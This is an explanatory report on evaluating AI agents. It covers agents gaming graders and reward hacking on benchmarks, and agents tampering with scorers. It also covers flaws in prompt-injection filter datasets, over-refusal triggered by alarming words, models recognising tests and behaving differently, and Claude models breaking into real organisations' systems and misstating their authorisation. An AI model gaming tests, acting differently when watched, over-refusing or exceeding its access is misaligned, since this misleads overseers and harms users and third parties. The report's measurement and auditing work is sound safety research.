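The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, searched the logs of its past tests for shortcuts that models had taken. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that it found two kinds. In "solution contamination", the model obtains information that gives away the answer. In "grader gaming", it passes the automatic check without doing what the task was meant to require.

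On Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles described earlier, models found answers or walkthroughs online in at least 0.3% of the logs and solved the puzzle that way. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents have to fix real software bugs and some of the tests are faulty, models looked up a later, repaired version of the code in at least 0.1% of the logs. In at least another 0.2%, they passed the tests with changes that would not have fixed the bug. The largest share was 4.8%, on a private version of CVE-Bench, where models were supposed to exploit a specific flaw to put a server into a certain state and several reached that state by cruder means.

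CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common. Every model it tested tried to guess the hidden string in at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which did not help because the grader restores the original tests first. BenchJack still got a near-perfect score on that benchmark another way, so a defence against the shortcuts models have already tried may not stop new ones.

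CAISI's percentages are minimums, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Leaks can also affect scores far more than one would expect from those percentages. CAISI's *Background* cites the company Scale AI, which found that blocking one website that hosts many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%.

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks and found much higher rates of shortcut use on some of them: 67.0% of the logs for one science benchmark and 66.7% of the tasks in another, AutoLab. They define a score as misleading when the benchmark exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the grader credits the result. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, it added 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

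Their definition is broad. In one AutoLab task, the agent was supposed to discover an efficient sorting procedure but submitted the best published one. Most people would not call that cheating, but the score no longer measures discovery. Rates from different audits are therefore hard to compare without knowing what each audit counted.

### Shortcuts planted in the data

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven agents would take a shortcut on small machine learning projects that they could also do honestly. The agent had to write a program that learned from one table of numbers, predicted a target value for each row of a second table, and scored as well as possible on those predictions. A third table, which the agent never saw, showed whether improvements on the second were real.

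The researchers planted a different shortcut in each of three kinds of task. In the first, the rows came from a limited set of sources, as if from particular users or devices, and the target y for each row was

y = β·x + b + noise.

Here x is the row's 50 measurements, β·x is a pattern that a program can learn without cheating, and b is a random amount fixed for each source. The same sources appeared in the first two tables, so a program could estimate b by averaging a source's known targets. This did not work on the third table, which had new sources. In the second kind of task, each row to be predicted had near-copies, with the same target, in the training table. Researchers created a similar overlap when they tested detectors on samples of the KDD training set. In the third kind, the labels were coin flips, so no program could do better than 50% without cheating.

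Two language models judged the finished work and classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, meaning they got a high score in a way that does not serve the task's purpose. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate was 82.5% for shared sources and 72.5% for near-copies, but 16.3% for coin flips.

In half the runs, the instructions also warned against leaks, duplicates and overlapping sources. The warning lowered the rate of shortcuts only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took shortcuts 8.3 percentage points more often with the warning than without it.

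The 57.1% includes more than deliberate cheating, because the judges also had to count ordinary optimisation that happened to produce a program that failed on the third table. Without the warning, the instructions forbade using the targets in the second table but not the source of each row, so averaging by source was arguably fair. The 54.0% is stronger evidence because those agents had been told what to avoid.

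Prasad and colleagues also report that six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges had classified as reward hacking. But agents that noticed the shortcut did not always question whether it was legitimate. DeepSeek V4 Pro described it as a successful strategy in 77.9% of such runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7%. Because the experiment used only three kinds of artificial task, it is better evidence that agents will take an easy shortcut than of how often they would do so in real research.

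### How agents differ from the classifiers of 1999

The classifiers of 1999 could use only the data they were given, so a researcher who examined the traffic closely enough could find every possible shortcut. But an agent chooses which files to open, which websites to visit and how many times to try again, so the shortcuts depend on the agent as well as the benchmark. An unchanged benchmark that worked well for one generation of models can therefore fail for the next. In CAISI's Cybench logs, only o3 and GPT-5, which were among the newest and most capable models CAISI had tested, solved puzzles with answers found online.

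METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents in one cybersecurity test had cooperated on large projects to fool or tamper with the automated scorer (METR, 2026).

A score can mislead without any such effort, as the do-nothing agent shows. CAISI therefore defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, not by whether the model knew it was breaking a rule. This is the right definition for judging a score, but whether the model knew still matters to anyone deciding whether to trust it with real work. Cheating also affects rankings, because a model that follows the spirit of the instructions can rank below one that does not.

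### Trivial baselines and isolated graders

A do-nothing run takes almost no effort, and it would have exposed the fault in tau-bench's airline tasks before release. But it cannot reveal shortcuts that take some work to reach, like those BenchJack used. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) tested for both problems in *OWE-Bench*, a set of 26 long engineering tasks such as designing an aircraft. They checked that an empty submission gets the lowest score and that the unchanged starting files get exactly the baseline score. They also told agents to score as highly as possible without doing the engineering, and in some of these trials gave them the grader's code.

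Their grader runs separately from the agent's workspace, without Internet access. It receives only the files the agent submits and uses a clean copy of the checking code. In 2,912 runs by 14 models, no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. BenchJack's failed patches suggest that this kind of separation is much easier to build in from the start than to add later.

Isolation does not help if the agent can find the answers elsewhere. Cutting off Internet access helps but makes some tests less realistic. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise in which coding tests run entirely offline, while agents in cybersecurity tests may install software and visit a short list of sites.

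OWE-Bench also scores each submission on hidden cases, which makes it harder to gain from a shortcut that works only on the examples provided. But hidden cases do not expose a shortcut if they contain the same artifact it relies on. The official KDD test set, for example, came from the same simulated air base as the training data, so it could contain the same artifacts.

### Reading the logs

A log records what an agent received, each step it took and what it submitted. Reading logs can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Kirgis and colleagues found the errors in tau-bench by first reading logs from tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that the better models failed more often than the weaker ones. They also found that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often as they did Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models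 had similar scores.

Few teams can read thousands of long logs by hand, so CAISI uses language models to review them. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, several models read each log along with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. Each model gave a confidence score from 1 to 10 that the agent had cheated, and CAISI counted the log as cheating if the average was at least 5. People then checked the successful cases.

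One objection to checking logs this way is that it replaces one unreliable grader with another. Kirgis and colleagues answer that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is far easier than completing a task of several thousand steps, and costs less than running more tests. This argument is persuasive for behaviour that leaves a trace, but less so for an agent that recalls the answer from its training data, because the log may show only that it did suspiciously little work. Wang and colleagues add that several studies have found such detectors unreliable, and that detectors act only after a model has exploited the test.

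Logs are also useful for repairing a benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues combined them with user reports and fresh runs of the reference solutions, and found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In 16 of the 28, the instruction and the grader disagreed, so correct work could fail. The repairs changed the ranking of 19 agents only slightly (rank correlation 0.958), although some agents moved by up to three places. An agent that had scored 60% would typically score about 64% on the repaired version, and some agents gained more. The maintainers changed only 57% of the tasks that AI auditors flagged, so people still had to decide what to repair.

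### Publishing an audit with the scores

Some developers now report how they checked their results. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the model developer Poolside, says that agents could exploit all four of the agent benchmarks it uses, through leaked code histories or web searches. Poolside removed the leaked histories, offered the repairs to the benchmarks' maintainers, and searched its own runs for cheating and found no significant amount. Reporting these checks is better than reporting only a score, but the report gives no count that readers could check, and Poolside has an interest in the result.

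Cole and colleagues used language models to check all 2,912 OWE-Bench runs for cheating, and people reviewed each case the models reported. Thirty-eight runs, or 1.3%, contained an attempt to exploit the test. Eight of the 38 had earned some credit, and Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 points, and no rank changed, so the cheating they found does not explain the ranking. Because people reviewed only the reported cases, nobody knows how many attempts the language models missed.

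The audit also covers only what counts as cheating, and most of the difference between visible and hidden scores in these runs came from something else. Submissions scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the cases the agents could see. The models' predictions of their own hidden scores were also too high, by 21 points on average. Gemini 4 Argon scored 35 points lower on the hidden cases, and it would have ranked fifth of the 14 models instead of eighth if Cole and colleagues had graded all of them on the visible cases.

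## Datasets of malicious prompts used to test safety filters

Many companies put a filter in front of a language model that reads each prompt (the text that a user or another program sends to the model) and blocks it if it looks malicious. Like an intrusion detector, the filter has to pick out a few hostile inputs from many harmless ones. Researchers also test filters much as they tested detectors on KDD Cup 99, by training them on labelled examples and then scoring them on other examples from the same collections.

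### What the collections contain

A harmful request is a direct request for something the model should not provide. A jailbreak disguises such a request, for example as role-play, to get it past the model's safety training. A prompt injection is text meant to override the operator's instructions to the model. It is indirect when the attacker hides it in an email, web page or file that an agent reads while working for someone else.

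*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) pooled about 105,000 prompts from 18 public collections, 47% of them malicious, and merged two collections that shared a format, leaving 17. Six of these held only malicious prompts and five held only harmless ones, such as emails from the energy company Enron. In those 11 collections, anything that reveals where a prompt came from also reveals its label.

A small invented example shows the danger. Suppose a researcher has three collections of 1,000 prompts each:

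- harmful requests that all begin "Write a tutorial"
- harmless office emails that all begin "Subject:"
- emails with malicious instructions hidden in them, which all begin "Email text:"

The researcher shuffles the 3,000 prompts, trains a filter on 2,400 and tests it on the other 600. The filter scores 100% by learning only to block two of the openings and let the third through. If the researcher trains it on the first two collections and tests it on the third, every email in its training data is harmless, so it may well let all 1,000 attacks through. It would also block harmless requests that begin like the attacks, such as a request to write a tutorial on pruning roses.

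Mosscap, a collection of attempts to make a model reveal a password, is a real case in Fomin's data that is almost as simple. In the form Fomin used, all 10,114 prompts include the same instruction, which gives the model the secret password "LIGHTHOUSE". A program that searched for this word would catch every Mosscap attack, probably with no false alarms, but would be useless anywhere else. Fomin did not test such a program, but did train a classifier to identify which collection a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

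### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Fomin's filter is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a prompt. Fomin first tested it in the usual way, with prompts from every collection in both the training and the test data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing, which researchers already used in other areas of machine learning, works differently:

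1. Remove one collection.
2. Train the filter on all the others.
3. Test it on the collection removed in step 1.
4. Put that collection back, remove the next one and train a new filter, until every collection has been the unseen one.
5. Pool the results and calculate the score.

The score is the AUC, the probability that the filter rates a randomly chosen malicious prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing, so the share of pairs it ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On the three other models that Fomin tested this way, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

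Six collections come with official test sets, and the size of the drop varies among them. Fomin used different samples for the two columns, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

| Collection | Contents | Accuracy, same collection in training | Accuracy, collection unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Half attacks, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Password attacks only | 99.5% | 79.4% |
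| Qualifire | 40% attacks | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless emails only | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% attacks | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Safeguard | 30% attacks | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron row matters most for protecting an agent that reads email. The filter flagged fewer than 1% of Enron emails when its training data included others from the collection, but about one in six when it did not.

Artifacts explain only part of the fall. Mosscap is one of very few collections of password attacks, so a filter trained without it faces a mostly new kind of attack as well as a new format. Intrusion detectors in 1998 also did much worse on new types of attack. Leave-one-dataset-out testing estimates how well a filter will do on a new source, but it can't separate these two causes.

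It can also overstate a filter's performance, because some collections resemble each other. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, are both lists of harmful requests. The filter caught 71.1% of the requests across the two when Fomin removed one at a time, but 44.6% when Fomin removed both.

### Which features were shortcuts

To see what the probe relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal numbers into many separate features. Ideally each feature stands for one idea, such as role-play. Fomin trained a classifier on these features and took the 50 with the largest weights. For each feature, Fomin calculated

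r = the smallest value of w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w,

where w is the feature's weight after training on everything and w₍₋ᵢ₎ is its weight after training without collection i. If r is close to 1, the feature matters about equally whichever collection is missing. If r is below 0.5, removing a single collection at least halves the weight, and Fomin counts the feature as a dataset-dependent shortcut.

By this rule, 14 of the 50 features (28%) were shortcuts. On Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the share was 44%. These shares depend on the chosen cut-off of 0.5. On Llama, cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 give shares of 14% and 56%.

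Removing the 14 shortcuts hardly changed the score, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts caused the fall in AUC. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small collections more weight, also failed to close the gap. One of them removed the information that best identified the collections, and accuracy on unseen collections got worse. This would make sense if some of the same features identify both a collection and an attack. When nearly every password attack comes from one source, a classifier can hardly tell which regularities belong to the attack and which to the source.

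### Existing guard models and indirect attacks

Fomin also tested PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, two filters from Meta of the kind often called guard models. In a third set-up, Fomin instructed Llama-3.1-8B itself to judge whether each prompt was safe. The table shows how all three did on indirect attacks, which in this test were instructions hidden in emails, code and tables.

| Filter | Indirect attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
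|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| LlamaGuard | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Fomin's probe, on unseen collections | 66.7% | 6.8% |

The probe's lead depends on the false alarm rate. When Fomin adjusted it to flag only 0.4% of harmless prompts, the same rate as PromptGuard 2, it caught 20.5% of the indirect attacks, fewer than PromptGuard 2 did. The judge's result varies with its instructions. On a slightly different set of prompts, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect attacks across four versions of its instructions, and the version that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

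False alarms matter more when attacks are rare, as Axelsson showed for intrusion detection. If one prompt in 1,000 were malicious and the rates in the table held, about one in 100 of the probe's alarms would be correct, compared with about one in 12 of PromptGuard 2's.

Fomin could not test PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard on attacks hidden in the replies of an agent's tools, because their input format has no place for tool descriptions. The judge could be tested, and it caught 21.5% of the attacks. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) tested three guard models on agents that browse the web, using a set that contained both attacks and harmless cases. The models caught between 2% and 33% of the attacks, and their overall accuracy was 51% to 52%, about chance. The paper proposes a competing filter, so its comparison may favor that filter, but its results agree with Fomin's.

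Filters also block harmless prompts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a filter with an F1 score above 0.98 on held-out data. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The filter blocked about a third of the harmless prompts on security-related subjects that they had collected from public sources. They chose these prompts to be hard, so the filter would block a smaller share of ordinary users' harmless prompts. But none of the three kinds of filter they trained had an alarm threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or more while blocking at most 10% of the hard prompts.

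Shire and Kim then expanded the training data with harmless prompts that resemble attacks. This almost eliminated false alarms on similar prompts they had prepared themselves, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. The filter had probably learned to recognise the style of the prepared prompts. If Shire and Kim had tested only on those, the problem would have looked solved.

Some filters work on collections they were not trained on. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) trained a detector for one kind of injection on Enron emails. The detector caught every attack in several unseen collections, including Wikipedia articles, while flagging 3.6% to 8.5% of harmless documents. Each collection supplied both harmless documents and documents with an inserted attack, so a document's source did not reveal whether it contained an attack. The result holds for documents cut to 100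 words, and longer ones need a different alarm threshold.

### Lists of harmful requests

AdvBench, with 520 requests, and HarmBench, with 510, also test whether the model itself refuses. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) calls such tests "refusal benchmarks" and describes them as harmful questions for which refusing is the only safe response. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), researchers developed HarmBench because earlier safety tests were fragmented and inconsistent. It has a fixed set of categories, a stated threat model and a repeatable scoring procedure.

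The trivial baseline for a refusal benchmark, a program that refuses everything, gets a perfect score. A refusal score is therefore not very informative without a second score on harmless requests.

The wording of the requests is another problem. *Intent Laundering* (2026) counted the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined and found that openly alarming expressions were unusually common. The paper argues that real wrongdoers rarely incriminate themselves so plainly. The counts show that a model could do well on these lists by reacting to vocabulary, though they cannot establish how wrongdoers write.

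Models react to vocabulary. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added a single alarming word, unrelated to the request, to 130 prompts that eight open models had been willing to answer. Refusals rose by between 10 and 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In a separate test on one of the models, adding especially alarming words to harmless prompts raised refusals by 37 points more than adding neutral words did. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the extra word as part of the request, so it had misread the request and not just matched a keyword. They conclude that safety tests should control for vocabulary. The largest model they tested has 27 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the strongest current models is unknown.

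Safety training may be one cause. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, took an open model that would answer almost anything and trained it to refuse harmful requests. A language model rewrote each harmful request to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. Before training, the open model refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests. After training only on harmful requests, it refused all of them, and after training that also included ordinary harmless requests, it still refused 71%.

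Xue and colleagues also tested the model on school mathematics problems. It refused 96% of them when the harmless part of its training data came from a general collection called Alpaca, but only 1% when the harmless examples were worded like the harmful ones. With Alpaca, the model could apparently tell harmful from harmless training examples by style, as a filter can tell collections apart. However, attacks on the model succeeded more often with the matched examples, 2% to 8% of the time compared with at most 1.4% before.

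Matching also helps in tests. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) builds sets of three prompts about the same task, one harmless, one ambiguous and one malicious, so a model can't get all three right by reacting to the topic alone. It checks the prompts for obvious clues in the wording and removes near-duplicates.

### Whether a safety score measures safety

If a bias test ranks models in nearly the same order as a mathematics test, a good result on the bias test might show only that a model is generally capable. To establish discriminant validity, researchers check that a test agrees more with tests of the same property than with tests of other properties. Agreement among tests of the same property is called convergent validity.

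*Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, compared each safety benchmark's ranking of chat models with their ranking by general capability. To measure capability, the researchers took the scores of 26 models on a dozen ability tests and calculated the single combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation.

Many of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. The rank correlation with capability was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which grades conversations by how well people would like the answers, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers. The ability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues called the resulting risk "safetywashing", in which a developer trains a larger model and presents the higher scores as progress on safety. A high correlation makes the score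 poor evidence that any specific safety work had an effect, though the property it measures can still be important, since a more capable model may well cause fewer accidents.

Model size may explain much of the overlap. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main factor behind a large set of benchmark results appeared to be a proxy for model size. Two tests can therefore agree simply because larger models do better on both.

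Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a much broader check on 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks by the property each was supposed to measure, into four capability groups, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety groups, such as bias and refusal. They dropped four benchmarks on which the leading models hardly differed from the average one, and four on which scores depended on answer format. They then compared how each pair of the remaining 48 ranked the models. For 37 of these, they also tested whether one underlying ability predicted the answers to both benchmarks in a pair as well as two separate abilities did.

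Safety benchmarks in the same group often correlated only weakly, and some correlations were near zero or negative for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe text. Desai and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the benchmarks are bad, because a word like "bias" may cover several things. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other, though some of the correlations with capability were negative. For instance, WMDP tests knowledge that could help somebody build weapons, so a more capable model tends to look less safe on it.

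BBQ is the clearest failure. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, asks who is strong, and offers "not answerable" as an option. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that this accuracy score is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

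Tests of refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) had the strongest evidence of validity. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and both kinds of test measured something distinct from capability. OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

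The grading method complicates this result. Benchmarks on which a language model grades free-form answers ranked models similarly, whatever they were supposed to measure. Most refusal tests work this way and most capability tests do not, so part of the difference between them may come from the grader. The grader cannot explain why models that score better on refusal tend to score worse on over-refusal, because both kinds of test use the same kind of grader. Measuring something other than capability also does not make a refusal test valid, since the test could mostly be measuring sensitivity to alarming words.

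Individual tasks can also be faulty. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 42.2% of those on safety and alignment, the highest share of any field, compared with 13.2% in mathematics. An automated audit will raise some false alarms, and it may raise more for safety, where the right answer is often a matter of judgement.

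### When a crude dataset is good enough

Flawed datasets are arguably still better than none. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude from their survey that benchmark scores remain useful evidence, and that HarmBench and a similar test, StrongREJECT, standardise important parts of safety testing. They also found no single procedure that developers apply consistently to the leading models.

Even crude data can expose a gross failure. Fomin tested two more filters, both built to detect prompt injection. Deepset's filter caught over 99.9% of indirect attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, while ProtectAI's flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts and caught 8% of indirect attacks. These errors are too large for any plausible artifact in the data to explain, so neither is a good general filter. However, a test must also suit the filter. ProtectAI's caught none of the plain harmful requests, but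 it was not designed to find them, so that result is not evidence against it.

A pass on such data means much less, because the filter may have passed by recognising the collection. The data also stay fixed when attackers change their methods. Fomin cites work in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adjusting their methods to each one.

Comparisons between filters are sound if none of the filters trained on the collections in the test, all of them run at the same false alarm rate, and the gap is large. AdvBench often fails the first condition because researchers commonly train filters on it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) still includes it in the training data, partly so that others can compare results. But the paper also tests its filters on separate collections, one of which mixes attacks with harmless prompts that contain attack-like wording, so including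 AdvBench does little harm.

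## Alignment tests that models recognise as tests

A refusal benchmark checks how a model answers one harmful request, while an alignment test gives the model a job, some tools and an opportunity to misbehave, and checks what it does. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes safety tests as measuring a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not its capabilities, and notes that the results help determine whether a model is ready to release.

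### How testers stage a scenario

Suppose testers want to know whether a model would hide a mistake from its employer. They invent a shipping company, write a few dozen emails between its fictional staff, and give the model a mailbox and a tool for editing the accounts. One email reveals that the model's last edit lost a customer's payment. The model can report the loss or quietly change the record. The testers run the scenario many times and count how often it does each.

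This is synthetic data, and testers use it for much the same reasons as Lincoln Laboratory did, and also because the situations of interest are rare in ordinary use. Often another language model stages these situations. In Anthropic's audits of each new Claude model, an automated auditor builds the environment, writes the messages from the supposed humans and tries to draw out misconduct.

McHugh's objection to the 1998 traffic applies here too, since someone has to show that the model behaves in the invented company as it would in a real one. This is harder if the model can tell that the company is invented. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment. A model that has this capability and acts on it could behave well in every test and badly in deployment.

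### A clue that can change behaviour

Staged scenarios contain artifacts, as the simulated traffic of 1999 did. For example, emails from ten different people may all be written in the same style. The one-byte detector applied the same rule to simulated and real traffic, but a model that recognises a test from such artifacts may behave differently than it would outside the test. The artifacts can therefore change the behaviour that the test is meant to measure.

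If a model recognises a test, the result could be biased in either direction. Li and colleagues point out that the model may behave well because it thinks somebody is checking, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. In tests of ability, it may underperform on purpose or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which a model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers, which goes further than most of the grader-gaming described earlier.

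A model that recognises a test may not say so, and it may or may not behave differently as a result. Researchers have measured recognition much more often than its effect on behaviour.

### How well models recognise tests

The most cited early result is from Needham and colleagues (2025). According to Li and colleagues, Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to tell the two apart. The best AUC, the score that Fomin used for prompt filters, was 0.83 (guessing would give 0.5). For transcripts of agents at work, it was 0.95.

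Li and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from live use, and the transcript's score was the share of "test" answers. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's models, the newest had the highest AUC.

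The mix of transcripts could explain part of this. About 76% of the test transcripts are chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, and the rest show agents using tools. A baseline that calls every chat a test and every agent session real would have an AUC of 0.60. That is well below 0.76, so the models were probably using more than the format.

Li and colleagues also found an artifact in how researchers had measured awareness. They had six models judge real-use transcripts written by each of the six, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variance in the scores, although it has nothing to do with whether the transcript came from a test. Taking all the real-use transcripts in a collection from one company could therefore change the ranking of the judges. Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts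 from the judge's own family of models, and apply a statistical correction where there are too few.

These figures come from asking the model directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. Nobody has tested whether it does.

### Awareness that models do not mention

Developers also count how often a model remarks, without being asked, that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models in its system card (the safety report published with a model). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an independent evaluator declined to assess a leading model because it mentioned being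 tested so often that the results would be unreliable.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues looked for signs of this in the internal activity of six open models. They averaged the difference in activity across 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. This gave a direction along which they could score any other prompt. At the best layer of each model, the direction separated questions from an honesty benchmark from real chats with an AUC above 0.7.

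They then had the models answer 1,000 questions from the same benchmark three times each, and another language model judged whether the answers showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed none. The internal signal hardly predicted which answers did. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 for every model, and for four of the six it was no better than for a random direction. Artificially adding the signal, however, made three of the four models they tried it on mention tests more often. Counting how often a model mentions tests is therefore a poor way to measure how much it has noticed, at least for open models of this size.

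Anthropic has reached the same view about its own models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5, also from June, states that awareness of being tested was significant and not always verbalised. The company now also examines its models' internal activity.

### Does awareness change what a model does?

The latest figure of this kind, from November, is in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and is cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43% of the audit transcripts, tools that read the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Such a link is closer to behaviour than a remark is, but it does not show what the model would have chosen if it had thought the situation was real. cheema objects that the card estimates neither the direction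 nor the size of the effect, so readers cannot tell how much less to trust the good audit results.

The direct way to find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to change only what the model is told about the test. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when one extra line told it that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate went from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model.

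peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and this comparison used one task. A second observation points the same way, though. Across a set of tasks with planted temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against roughly 30% for the next most honest model. On a task from an ordinary benchmark, where the exploitable flaw was an accident, it cheated too. This would make sense if the model had learned to recognise bait, and the low rate on the planted tasks would then be too flattering.

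In OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how often agents did the right thing when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle during long tasks, both in tests and in comparable situations in real use. Unexpectedly, all six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was right or wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. For example, an agent that believes a test is about persistence might push past a warning that it would heed in real use.

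The two results are less contradictory than they look. The line that peralice added also described what the benchmark measured, so it partly stated the objective, and Fable 5.2 may differ from OpenAI's models. Testers cannot simply adjust for awareness by assuming that it inflates safety scores, as artifacts inflated the scores of intrusion detectors, because in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison the tests made the models look worse than they were.

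### When models took real systems for a simulation

A model can also mistake a real system for part of a test. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. The instructions had told the models that they had no Internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available.

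In July Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the real Internet a simulation and so appeared to believe it was one. It withdrew that account in its full assessment in September, writing that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now found two faults in the models' judgement: they read evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and they were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

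The main evidence for biased reading concerns Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged about 1% that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not raised the question for the rest.

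The gap between 79% and 1% somewhat overstates the bias, because the model in the incident had read instructions that gave it a legitimate reason to expect a simulation, and the separate copies had not. In a second experiment without this weakness, Anthropic replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to a harmful plan, and added signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. A single plain statement that the machine was on the public Internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of those runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

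The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had. An unreleased research model checked whether its surroundings were real and drew the wrong conclusion. It stopped when it recognised a real company, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that moment, so it probably stopped by luck.

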